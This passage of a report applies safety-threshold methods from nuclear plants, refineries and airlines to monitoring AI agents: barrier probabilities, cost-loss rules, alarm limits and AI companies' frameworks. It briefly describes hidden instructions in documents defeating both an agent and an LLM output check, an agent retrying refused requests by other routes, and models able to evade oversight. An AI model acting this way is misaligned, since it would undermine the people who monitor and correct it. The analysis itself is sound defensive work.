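| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The operator analyses the cause, and the NRC sends an extra inspection to check the analysis |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC makes a wider inspection and holds a public meeting, and the operator examines whether its safety culture contributed |
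| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | The NRC makes its broadest extra inspection, outsiders assess the safety culture, and the operator is expected to meet the commissioners, normally within six months. The NRC also considers orders, up to shutting the plant |

The NRC describes the responses as following directly from the thresholds, so a single white finding triggers the extra inspection. Managers can depart from the matrix only with the approval of the agency's top staff official, who must inform the commissioners. The scheme is therefore a fairly strict tripwire, since an official who wants to do less than the matrix requires must request permission in writing.

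Small findings can also add up. Three white findings in one area of safety, such as emergency preparedness, bring the same response as one yellow. Under the 2021 rules, six findings in a year that share an underlying weakness count as a theme, even if all six are green.

The NRC can allow for uncertainty when it assigns a band. At Davis-Besse it rated the lid red, the pumps white and the sump yellow. Its best estimate put the sump in the white band, but that result depended so heavily on the assumptions that the NRC supported yellow, in effect adding a safety buffer.

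The regulator uses the colours to judge the operator, and the precursor programme to learn from events whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1998 the commissioners said that the programme should remain independent of licensing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine industries and finds that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report.

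### Raising the lowest line

In March 2026 the NRC voted to loosen the lowest level of this scheme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the changes, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent and will lead to fewer recorded findings of very low significance. The NRC's stated reasons are 25 years of improving performance and inspections that took many hours and found little. Congress and the president had also instructed it to reduce the burden on operators.

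Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new tests, which took effect on 18 May. A fault is now minor, and therefore not a finding, if the affected safety system could still do its job without repairs or workarounds. A finding is green if equipment that protects against floods, earthquakes or severe weather was degraded for more than a day but less than 14 days. The rules for judging findings above green have not changed.

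Clear numbers should make inspectors in different regions more consistent, and a regulator that records every trivial fault will have less time for the serious ones. But recording fewer findings leaves fewer to count toward the six-finding rule. Unless the NRC lowers the threshold of six, there will probably be fewer themes, whether or not the plants have improved. The NRC has asked its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December 2028.

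### Refineries and the four tiers

Refineries have many more kinds of equipment than reactors, and no regulator scores each of their leaks by probability. They mostly use a simpler scheme, Recommended Practice 754, which the American Petroleum Institute first published in 2010 after investigators of the Texas City explosion asked for indicators of this kind. It has four tiers and mainly counts losses of primary containment, which are escapes of material from the pipe or vessel that should hold it.

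Tier 1 covers the largest releases and those with the worst consequences. An outdoor release of 500 kilograms of flammable gas within an hour is Tier 1 even if the gas never ignites, and so is a smaller release that kills someone. Tier 2 covers lesser releases, starting at 50 kilograms within an hour for the same gas. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous materials, so a small leak of a highly toxic gas can fall in the same tier as a large leak of a less dangerous one.

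Events in Tier 3 put a demand on a safety system or use up a safety margin, usually without a serious release. A pressure-relief valve might open as designed, or the liquid in a tower might rise above its safe operating limit. Tier 4, the last tier, covers operating discipline and doesn't require an event. For example, a refinery that has promised to inspect its relief valves every year might record that a tenth of the inspections are overdue. A late inspection makes it more likely that the valve won't open when the pressure rises (Tier 3), and that gas will escape as a result (Tier 1 or 2).

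The upper tiers use the same definitions everywhere, so companies can publish their counts and compare them. The lower tiers depend on limits that each site chooses for itself. A site can therefore halve its Tier 3 count by widening its safe operating limits, and nobody outside would know. This is a good reason to keep comparisons between companies to Tiers 1 and 2, and to have someone other than the plant manager approve changes to the limits.

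Even the published definitions change. The 2016 edition raised the fire damage threshold for a Tier 1 release from $25,000 to $100,000. Some fires that would previously have counted as Tier 1 no longer did, so a fall in the count around that time doesn't by itself show that refineries had fewer fires.

### Airlines and flight-data monitoring

Airlines use flight-data monitoring to examine flights on which nothing went wrong, whereas reactor operators and refineries report when something has gone wrong. Flight recorders store speed, height, descent rate and many other measurements. After the flight, software compares these with set limits and logs each breach. European rules require such a programme for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes, while airlines in the United States run theirs voluntarily.

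A common limit is a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute during the last 1,000 feet of descent before landing. Another is a speed of 20 knots above the reference speed for landing. An aircraft that arrives too fast or too steeply may touch down hard or run off the end of the runway. Most such landings end safely, but with less margin for error.

Airlines usually grade exceedances by size. A slight one goes into the statistics. After a large one, an analyst may contact the crew to find out what happened, because the data show that the aircraft was fast but not why. (Confidential reports from pilots can supply the reasons.)

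An airline takes its initial limits from the aircraft's manual and its own procedures, then adjusts them once it sees what normal flights look like. A fixed limit can be wrong for a particular airport. On the usual 3-degree approach, an aircraft flying at 130 knots descends at about 690 feet per minute. On London City Airport's 5.5-degree approach, the same aircraft would descend at nearly 1,270 feet per minute. Every correct landing there would break the limit of 1,000 feet per minute, and analysts would soon learn to ignore the alarm, so the airline needs a separate limit for that runway.

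Flight-data monitoring also lets an airline calculate how often deviations happen, because it knows how many flights it has recorded. If fast approaches rise from 2 per cent of landings to 3 per cent, the airline can look for a cause before one leads to an accident. The NRC's precursor count can't provide a rate of small deviations, because operators report only events that meet the reporting rules.

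### A barrier calculation for the document company

The document company from earlier can use the same arithmetic for its AI agent. The harm to be prevented is a wide leak of customers' files to public web addresses. The starting event is a request for another customer's file. Suppose that the company now has four barriers, with failure rates invented for the example:

- Access controls refuse the request, and fail 1 time in 1,000.
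- An output check looks for other customers' data in whatever the agent writes, and fails 1 time in 20.
- A network rule stops the agent from posting to public addresses, and fails 1 time in 50.
- An automatic cut-off halts the agent once it has touched several accounts, and fails 1 time in 10.

If the failures are independent, the chance that one wrong request ends in a wide leak is 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 10 million. Once a barrier has failed, its probability of failure becomes 1. So if the agent has already read the dentist's folder, the chance of a wide leak rises to 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

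The NRC's other calculation, for broken equipment, applies to the wrongly set permission. If the agent makes about ten wrong requests a day and the permission stays wrong for ten days, each of the 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a wide leak, instead of 1 in 10 million. The chance of a wide leak over the ten days is therefore about 1 in 100.

The company also has to choose its thresholds. It might have an engineer review anything at or above 1 in 100,000 on the same day, and suspend the agent at 1 in 1,000. It has no reason to copy the NRC's figures, since a leak of business files is less serious than a meltdown.

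| Event | Barriers lost | Chance of a wide leak | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refused request | None | 1 in 10 million | Log it |
| 100 refused requests in a day | None | 1 in 100,000 | Review |
| Agent reads the dentist's folder | Access controls | 1 in 10,000 | Review |
| Payroll page reaches the bakery | Access controls and output check | 1 in 500 | Suspend |
| Permission wrong for ten days | Access controls, for about 100 requests | 1 in 100 | Suspend |

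By this score, the wrong permission is five times as serious as the leaked payroll page, although it may have harmed nobody. The score also depends on how long the fault lasts. If a daily check had caught the permission after one day, the score would have been 1 in 1,000, so the check is worth having.

The company's earlier rule suspended the agent after more than 20 refusals in a day. By this calculation, 20 refusals add up to a probability of only 2 in a million, well below the threshold for a review. But the calculation relies on the barriers' past failure rates, which no longer apply if the agent has changed or someone is manipulating it. A sudden jump in refusals could be a sign of either, so there is still a case for an alarm on the count, though a review would be more proportionate than suspension.

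In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems also report the loss of a barrier. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The argument would consist of specific claims, each backed by evidence. One might be that the system can't help a technically able non-specialist find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. If the developer saw in a user's logs that the system had found such a flaw, it would have to report this even if the attack then failed.

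This is a sensible way to define an incident when no one has yet been hurt, but the proposed definition sets no minimum for how much a claim must be weakened. Almost any surprising output could weaken some claim slightly and so count as an incident. The NRC drops about 85 per cent of its reports at the first reading, and an AI agency would need a similar filter.

### AI barriers can fail together

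The calculation for the agent multiplied four failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they won't be. The access controls and the network rule may both rely on the same service to identify the agent, so a bad update to that service could disable both. If the output check is a language model, a document with hidden instructions might make both the agent and the check fail at once.

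Even a little dependence changes the result. Suppose that in 1 case out of 100, whatever defeats the access controls also defeats the other three barriers. The chance of a wide leak after the agent has read the dentist's folder is then

1/100 + 99/100 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/99

This is about 100 times the earlier figure, so the event moves from review to suspension. Nearly all of the new figure comes from the shared cause, so improving the output check would hardly help.

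Nuclear engineers know that safety systems meant to be independent can share a cause of failure. At Davis-Besse, the emergency cooling systems all drew on the same sump, so a single blockage could have stopped them together. Engineers can at least inspect the pipes for such links, but the document company would find it hard to measure how often its barriers share a cause of failure. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 recorded failures of the access controls, none of which took the other barriers down, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a shared cause accounts for no more than 1 in 100 of those failures. Rather than wait for that many real failures, it can switch off the controls in a test copy, but this will reveal only the kinds of failure its engineers thought to try.

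Unlike a stuck valve, an agent that is refused a file may also try again by rephrasing the request, using a different tool or asking another agent. A control that fails once in 1,000 requests therefore offers much less protection against an agent that makes 500 attempts and learns from each one than against a single request.

### Failure rates are uncertain and soon out of date

The rates may be badly wrong, even in an industry with decades of operating records. For years the NRC's models for reactors of this type used a sump failure probability of 5 in 100,000, from a 1989 study. For Davis-Besse the NRC used 1 in 5 after a large break, which is 4,000 times as high. Some of the difference came from the debris at that plant, but the NRC also warned that the usual figures might be too low for sumps in general.

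Models can also omit whole paths to an accident. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and in 2024 most of the models still did not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts have to assess those separately, often without a numerical estimate. A first event tree for an AI agent will surely have larger gaps.

The document company can test some barriers directly. About 3,000 planted requests without a failure would support the estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the access controls, if the test requests resemble real ones. For the other barriers, it can check whether the classification changes under different assumptions, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. If the output check fails 1 time in 2 instead of 1 in 20, the score for reading the dentist's folder rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is the threshold for suspension. The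 estimate for a new and lightly tested check could plausibly be that far off, so the company would do better to suspend the agent after any unauthorised access until it knows more.

The company's measurements will also go out of date quickly. The debris problem at Davis-Besse had existed since the plant was built, and a reactor's pumps stay much the same for years, so evidence about them accumulates. An AI agent, however, may get a new model every month. The access controls might work as before, but the number of wrong requests could rise tenfold, and the output check might miss the new model's way of paraphrasing a payroll. The company would have to repeat its tests with each release, and it should rely most on barriers that don't depend on a model's behaviour.

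In the meantime it can borrow the airlines' method, which needs no failure probabilities. It can turn its count of files opened outside the customer's account into a rate across all tasks, including the thousands that end well, and investigate any release that shifts the rate from its usual level. Like the airline at London City, it will need different limits for different work, because an agent that compares prices across suppliers opens more folders than one that prepares a tax summary.

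## How high should a threshold be set?

The document company's two levels, 1 in 100,000 for a review and 1 in 1,000 for suspension, were round numbers that suited the example. A company can set better levels by weighing the harm a response would prevent against the response's downsides. It then has to convert the resulting probability into something its staff can count, such as events per week. These counts vary by chance even when nothing has changed.

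### The cost-loss rule

A council that grits its roads pays for the grit whether or not ice forms. If it leaves the roads alone and ice does form, it pays for the accidents. Meteorologists have analysed choices like this since the early twentieth century. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the harm occurs, p the probability that it will occur if nobody acts, and e the share of the loss that acting averts. The expected costs are

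Not acting: p × L

Acting: C + p × (1 − e) × L

Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × e × L, so the rule is to act when

p > C/(e × L)

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson derives the version for complete protection, where e is 1 and the level is C/L. He also collects ratios from real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

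The developer that supplies the document company's language model is a much larger firm with many such customers. It suspects a flaw in a tool that lets agents handle files. Withdrawing the tool for two weeks would cost $2 million. A widespread leak would cost $500 million, and withdrawal would avert only 80 per cent of that loss, because criminals may already have copied some files.

$2 million/(0.8 × $500 million) = 0.005

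The developer should withdraw the tool once the chance of a wide leak passes 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. Withdrawing it at that level is the right decision even though, 199 times out of 200, there would have been no wide leak.

Companies can easily overestimate e. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that an alarm relying on a person's response cuts risk tenfold at most, unless the plant manages the alarm as a full safety system. That corresponds to an e of about 0.9 at most, in an industry with trained operators on shift. If customers ignore the developer's withdrawal notice and e is only 0.2, the level rises to 2 per cent, because a weak response is worth its cost only when the danger is greater.

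The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions. That isn't enough if a single large loss would bankrupt the firm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss is lowest when the forecaster warns on 8 per cent of the harmless days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest at 23 per cent. A firm that fears bankruptcy should therefore act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

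Roulston and Smith (2004) argue that the best threshold can instead be higher than C/L, because people who have sat through many false alarms stop complying, and a warning that nobody follows prevents no harm. This matters for a notice sent to thousands of customers, but much less when the developer can switch off the tool without their help.

### When nobody agrees on the loss

Because L is in the denominator, the level falls towards zero as L grows. Anyone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss has to act on any probability above zero, at any finite cost. They would also have to avoid any response that might make extinction slightly more likely, and almost any response might. These requirements conflict, so the formula can't help them choose a threshold.

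More often L is finite but people disagree about its size. An executive who puts the loss from the leak at $50 million would have the developer act at 5 per cent, while one who puts it at $5 billion would have it act at 0.05 per cent. Koessler and colleagues list some of the judgements behind such disputes, including how much to value a human life, how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high.

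It often helps to turn the formula round and calculate how large the loss would have to be for the response to pay for itself:

L = C/(e × p)

If the engineers put p at 0.01 per cent, withdrawing the tool is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $25 billion. Both executives' figures are well below that, so they can agree to leave the tool in place without settling whose is right. If the engineers put p at 0.1 per cent, the break-even loss is $2.5 billion, which is between the two figures, so the disagreement affects the decision and somebody with authority has to settle it.

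Some industries use a fixed limit on probability so that nobody has to put a value on the loss each time. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the annual risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

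A fixed limit also stops a company from lowering its estimate of the loss when the response becomes expensive. But choosing the limit still requires a judgement about what lives are worth, which is why Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose it.

### Most alarms about rare events are false

To apply the rule, the developer needs a probability, which it has to estimate from the flags raised by an automatic monitor. Suppose its customers run 10 million sessions a day, and 1 in 100,000 contains a true precursor, such as an attempt to make an agent access another customer's files. The monitor flags 90 per cent of these sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

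True flags: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.9 = 90

False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is genuine, although the monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless sessions. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Catching every true precursor would hardly help, since it would add only ten genuine flags to the 90. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the genuine share to about 8 per cent. Stephenson finds more generally that as an event becomes rarer, the expected loss depends less on how many events the warnings catch and more on how many false alarms they produce.

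If an analyst needs ten minutes per flag, 10,090 flags take nearly 1,700 hours a day. The usual remedy is staged review, in which a fast check covers everything and each later check is slower, more careful and applied to fewer cases. The developer might have a second model read each flagged session in full. If that model keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false flags remain. Analysts can review those in about 30 hours, a day's work for four people.

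Each stage misses some real cases, so the developer now misses 19 true precursors a day instead of 10. The second stage may also perform worse than its test results suggest. The false flags that reach it are the harmless sessions that looked most suspicious to the first monitor, so they may well look suspicious to the second. If the second stage keeps 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, analysts face about 1,000 false flags. The developer should therefore test the second model on sessions that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

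Staged review also produces a count of precursors that analysts have confirmed, which is a better number to set a threshold on than the raw count of flags. If true precursors doubled, the confirmed count would double too, but the raw count would rise by only 90. Nobody would notice that rise, because the raw count varies by about 100 from day to day by chance.

### Setting a limit on a count

The document company works on a smaller scale. Its engineers investigate refused requests and confirm about four cases a week in which hidden instructions in a customer's document misled the agent. How many confirmed cases in one week should trigger an alarm?

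Statisticians describe counts of independent events at a steady rate with the Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup> × μ<sup>k</sup>/k!

(Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the share of the loss averted.) With μ = 4, the chance of 10 or more events in a week is 0.81 per cent, so an alarm set at 10 goes off falsely about once every 123 weeks, or 2.4 years. If the true rate doubles to 8, the chance rises to 28 per cent a week, and the alarm takes an average of 3.5 weeks to go off. Engineers call these average waiting times run lengths and usually choose a limit by comparing them, as *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) explains.

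| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubled rate | Average time to catch a rise of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a week | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 9 a week | 47 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 10 a week | 2.4 years | 3.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 12 a week | 21 years | 8.9 weeks | 50 weeks |

Lowering the alarm limit from 10 to 8 adds about 2.2 false alarms a year and catches a doubling 1.7 weeks sooner. If the company expects one doubling a year, the lower limit is worthwhile when a week's delay does more harm than about 1.3 false alarms. That is surely the case if a false alarm only takes up an engineer's afternoon with the logs. If a false alarm triggers a suspension that stops several thousand businesses from working, the company might prefer 10.

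The calculation assumes that the events are independent, but often they aren't. One malicious document sent to forty customers can produce a burst of cases in a single week. In a Poisson distribution, the variance of the weekly count equals its average. If clustering makes the variance twice the average, an alarm set at 10 goes off falsely about once every 22 weeks under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered counts. The company can reduce the problem by counting each malicious document once, however many customers received it.

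Tracking more counts also produces more false alarms. A company that tracks 20 precursors, each with a false alarm every 2.4 years, will have one about every six weeks. England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths, described in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, covers around 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, or up to 16,000 combinations. If each combination had a false alarm every 2.4 years, the system would produce about 7,000 a year. A system of that size needs much stricter limits on each count.

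### Catching small rises that last

A weekly limit is slow to catch a modest rise because it uses only the current week's count. With an alarm at 10, the company takes 12 weeks on average to notice a 50% rise in its rate. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the small excesses from week to week.

Each week the company adds the new count to its running total and subtracts 5, which is halfway between the normal rate of 4 and the rate of 6 it wants to catch. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. It sounds the alarm when the total reaches 7. Suppose the weekly counts are 5, 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7. The total goes 0, 2, 3, 6, 6, 8, and the alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single week's count reached 10.

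The reset to zero stops good months from offsetting later bad ones. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives this as the reason a CUSUM quickly detects a surgeon's decline even after a run of successes.

Under the Poisson assumption, this chart gives a false alarm about once every two years, only slightly more often than the alarm at 10. It detects a 50% rise in about 7 weeks instead of 12, and a doubling in 3 weeks instead of 3.5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports a bigger gap for small shifts in a continuous measurement. When the average moves by one standard deviation, a common form of CUSUM takes about 10 observations to detect the change and a single-point limit takes 44, even though the CUSUM has fewer false alarms. The single-point limit is slightly faster for very large jumps, so engineers often run both.

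An alarm from either method shows only that the rate has probably changed. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, researchers applied CUSUM to a year of births and found 27 babies with low scores on a standard health check, ten more than expected. They advise investigators to check the data first, since a recording error can produce the same signal. At the document company, a new logging system might also set off the alarm.

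### Allowing for growth in use

As use grows, an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off more often even if the agent behaves no worse. If the document company's customers double the number of tasks they give the agent, the company should expect 8 precursors a week, and its alarm at 10 will go off every three or four weeks.

Doubling the limit to 20 would set it too high, because chance variation grows more slowly than the average. With 8 expected, an alarm at 16 has about the same false-alarm rate as the old alarm at 10. It also catches a doubled rate in 1.9 weeks instead of 3.5, since a larger count contains more information. A CUSUM can make the same correction every week by subtracting an amount based on the number of tasks that week. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (2022), which looks for COVID-19 hotspots, similarly accounts for the number of tests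 in each county.

But if use grows tenfold while the rate per task stays the same, the company has ten times as many opportunities for a wide leak each week. It should therefore keep a second limit on the total, based on the cost-loss rule. The company can use the adjusted limit to detect changes in the agent and the limit on the total to decide whether the risk is still acceptable.

### Working back from the response time

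A trigger is too late if the harm becomes unacceptable before anyone can stop it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that alarm levels in industrial plants should leave operators enough time to respond before conditions escalate. The company can use this principle to calculate its safety buffer by working backwards from the unacceptable level of harm.

Say that the document company considers 1,000 leaked files unacceptable. If the number of leaked files grows by 50 a day and the response takes five days, 250 more will leak after the alarm, so the trigger belongs at 750. If the number doubles at regular intervals, the formula is

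Trigger = U/2<sup>T/d</sup>

where U is the unacceptable level, T the response time and d the doubling time. For a leak that doubles daily and takes five days to stop, the trigger is 1,000/32, or about 31 files.

| Leaked files double every | Trigger for a five-day response | Trigger for a one-day response | Trigger for a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 500 | 870 | 990 |
| 1 day | 31 | 500 | 970 |
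| 6 hours | Less than 1 | 62 | 890 |

For the leak that doubles every six hours, a five-day response is too slow at any threshold, because the trigger would have to go off before the first file leaked. The company can instead respond faster, for example by letting software suspend the agent without waiting for a manager. It can also move the trigger to an earlier step toward the leak, such as the wrongly set permission.

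Response time starts when the harm does, so it includes the time it takes to notice. The alarm at 10 precursors a week takes 3.5 weeks on average to catch a doubled rate, but more than nine weeks about one time in 20. A company that bases its buffer on the average delay will be late in many of the cases that matter. It should use a slow but plausible response time and a fast but plausible growth rate, because nobody will know in the first days of a leak how fast it is growing.

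By this reasoning, a weekly count is useless against anything that doubles daily, so the document company needs at least two kinds of trigger. The first is a count of precursors, which can reveal a slow deterioration in the agent or a rise in attacks on it. The second is any single request that succeeds when the controls should have blocked it, which has to set off a response on its own within the hour.

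### Graded levels and graded responses

A wide safety buffer means more false alarms, which a company can afford only if the first response costs little. The cost-loss rule gives each response its own threshold. Suppose the developer of the file-handling tool can pay engineers to review the logs, limit the tool to vetted customers, or withdraw it as before. The costs and shares for the two milder options are invented.

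| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Level if this were the only option | Level with the milder options available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the logs | $2,000 | 0.2 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Limit the tool to vetted customers | $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Withdraw the tool | $2 million | 0.8 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The last column is higher because a severe response has to justify itself against the next milder one, not against doing nothing. Withdrawal costs $1.9 million more than limiting the tool and averts a further 30 per cent of the loss, so it is worth choosing when

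p > $1.9 million/(0.3 × $500 million) ≈ 1.3%

Between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent, withdrawing the tool is better than doing nothing, but restricting it is better still. A company whose only response is withdrawal will therefore either withdraw tools it could have restricted or, more likely, delay acting. Preparing a milder response lets the company act earlier.

The estimates of p are too rough to distinguish 1.2 per cent from 1.4. They are mainly useful for ordering the responses and showing roughly how far apart the levels should be, which here is a factor of about 20 to 30 at each step. The developer can then tie each response to something observable, using barrier probabilities like those in the nuclear industry's event trees to link the two.

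### Too many alarms

A set of triggers can overwhelm the people who have to respond, even if each trigger is sensible by itself. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales injured 26 people. In the ten minutes before it, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Safety Lore*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds. The alarms came so fast that the operators cancelled them as a nuisance without necessarily noticing what they were.

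The process industries have since agreed on numerical targets. The main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA 18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for each operator:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
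| Busiest 10 minutes | No more than 10 alarms |
| Time spent in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Less than 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The target of one alarm per ten minutes on average is based on the time an operator needs to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Real plants have often far exceeded this target, which equals 144 alarms a day. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

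These targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. An analyst who has to read a long AI session and decide what the agent was trying to do may well need more than ten minutes. The developer can still use the same method by counting the alarms per analyst, finding the few triggers that produce most of them and fixing those first. HSE's rule that every alarm must have a defined response is a good test of which alarms to replace with log entries.

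A manager under pressure may raise every threshold until the staff can handle the alarms. The thresholds then depend on the size of the team instead of the danger. If the cost-loss rule justifies more alarms than the team can handle, the company needs a better filter or more analysts, and should include the analysts' pay in C. If it can afford neither, raising the thresholds is still better than leaving analysts to ignore alarms at random, but somebody should record which dangers the company has stopped looking for.

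### Standing down

Companies usually take more care over when to start a response than when to end it. Suppose the document company sounds its alarm at 10 precursors in a week and cancels it after any week with fewer than 10. If the true rate has doubled to 8, 72 per cent of weeks will have fewer than 10, so the company will usually cancel the alarm a week later without having fixed anything. If this happens several times, its engineers will conclude that the alarm means little.

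The remedy is to set the stand-down level well below the alarm level. In the process industries, an alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when there are fewer than five in ten minutes. The document company could stand down only after two weeks in a row with 4 precursors or fewer. If the precursor rate is still double its normal level, any given pair of consecutive weeks has only about a 1 in 100 chance of meeting that condition. If the rate has returned to normal, the company will wait about four weeks on average before standing down, which is tolerable when the response is extra log reviews.

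A drop in precursors doesn't show that a suspended agent is safe to restart. The agent makes no requests while it is switched off, so the count falls to zero whether or not the fault has been fixed. Before restarting it, the company needs to explain what happened and test that the repair works. Someone other than the manager who is losing revenue should approve the restart.

Since the repair may have failed, the company should also be more alert just after a restart. One simple way, described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is to restart the CUSUM at half its alarm level instead of zero. In the paper's example, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35. It also shortens the average interval between false alarms, but by less than a tenth.

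Temporary mutes also need an end date. Plant operators can "shelve" an alarm that keeps going off for a known reason, and the control system restores it after a set time. An engineer who mutes a noisy trigger during a software migration should have to renew the mute every day, because otherwise it will probably stay in place after the migration ends.

### Setting a first level without a baseline

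A new product has no record of normal weeks. The document company could run its monitoring for ten weeks before choosing a limit, but it would still know the baseline only roughly. If it counted 40 precursors in that time, its estimate would be 4 a week, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.9 to 5.4. An alarm set at 10 a week would go off falsely once in 22 years if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and about every 20 weeks if it were at the top. The company should treat its first limit as provisional and recalculate it as the data come in.

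The company also shouldn't leave the agent without a trigger during those ten weeks. It can review every precursor individually, which amounts to a threshold of one. At four precursors a week, this takes little work, and reviewers learn which events are harmless. For severe responses, the company doesn't need a baseline, because it can derive the threshold from the consequences using the cost-loss rule and a rough event tree.

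*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar proposal for a hypothetical government project to build highly capable AI, though its thresholds concern capabilities rather than incidents. Technical teams would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that would pause development, and the reporting levels would be very conservative while the science of testing AI models is immature. This is sensible as long as a report causes little disruption. Setting the pause threshold just as conservatively would be disruptive and lead to constant arguments for exemptions.

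A low first threshold will almost certainly need to rise. If the company raises it each time it goes off, the threshold will follow the agent's behaviour upwards and never give a useful warning. Software that recalculates the baseline from recent weeks has the same flaw, because a slow deterioration gradually becomes part of the baseline. It is safer to set a review date in advance and raise the threshold then only if investigators have found the extra alarms harmless.

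Ten quiet weeks also can't show that the baseline is acceptable. Four precursors a week may be normal for this agent and still be too many, just as a factory can have a steady but terrible accident rate. A limit based on the usual count will never go off in that case, because the count hasn't changed. The company has to multiply the rate by the chance that each precursor leads to a wide leak, and compare the result with the level at which it has agreed to act. If each of the four has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a wide leak, the risk is about 1 in 500 a year, which would justify spending a good deal on better barriers before any alarm has gone off.

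## What do AI companies' own safety rules trigger on?

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish for severe or catastrophic risks trigger mainly on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do in tests. Incidents usually serve as evidence for a later judgement. The clearest exception is a rule OpenAI introduced in August 2026, under which one serious alert can stop work within about an hour.

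### Google DeepMind's three kinds of level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define a CCL, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to such harm and asks what minimum set of abilities the model would need. This is much like drawing an event tree without the probabilities.

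Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if that version is notably more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. A model could therefore pass a critical capability level (CCL) between assessments. To prevent this, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the CCLs, so that an alert goes off if a model might reach a CCL before the next assessment. Google gives no figure for the size of this safety buffer.

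Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which concern "significant" harm that falls short of severe. A model reaches the first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", creating a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm".

The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. Google defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

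| Level | What it marks | Where it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | Risk of significant harm | CBRN; stealth and situational awareness | Safeguards in proportion, and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Alert threshold | A CCL may be near | Every domain with a CCL | Expert analysis and a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | Heightened risk of severe harm | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | Stronger safeguards, and a written argument that they are enough |

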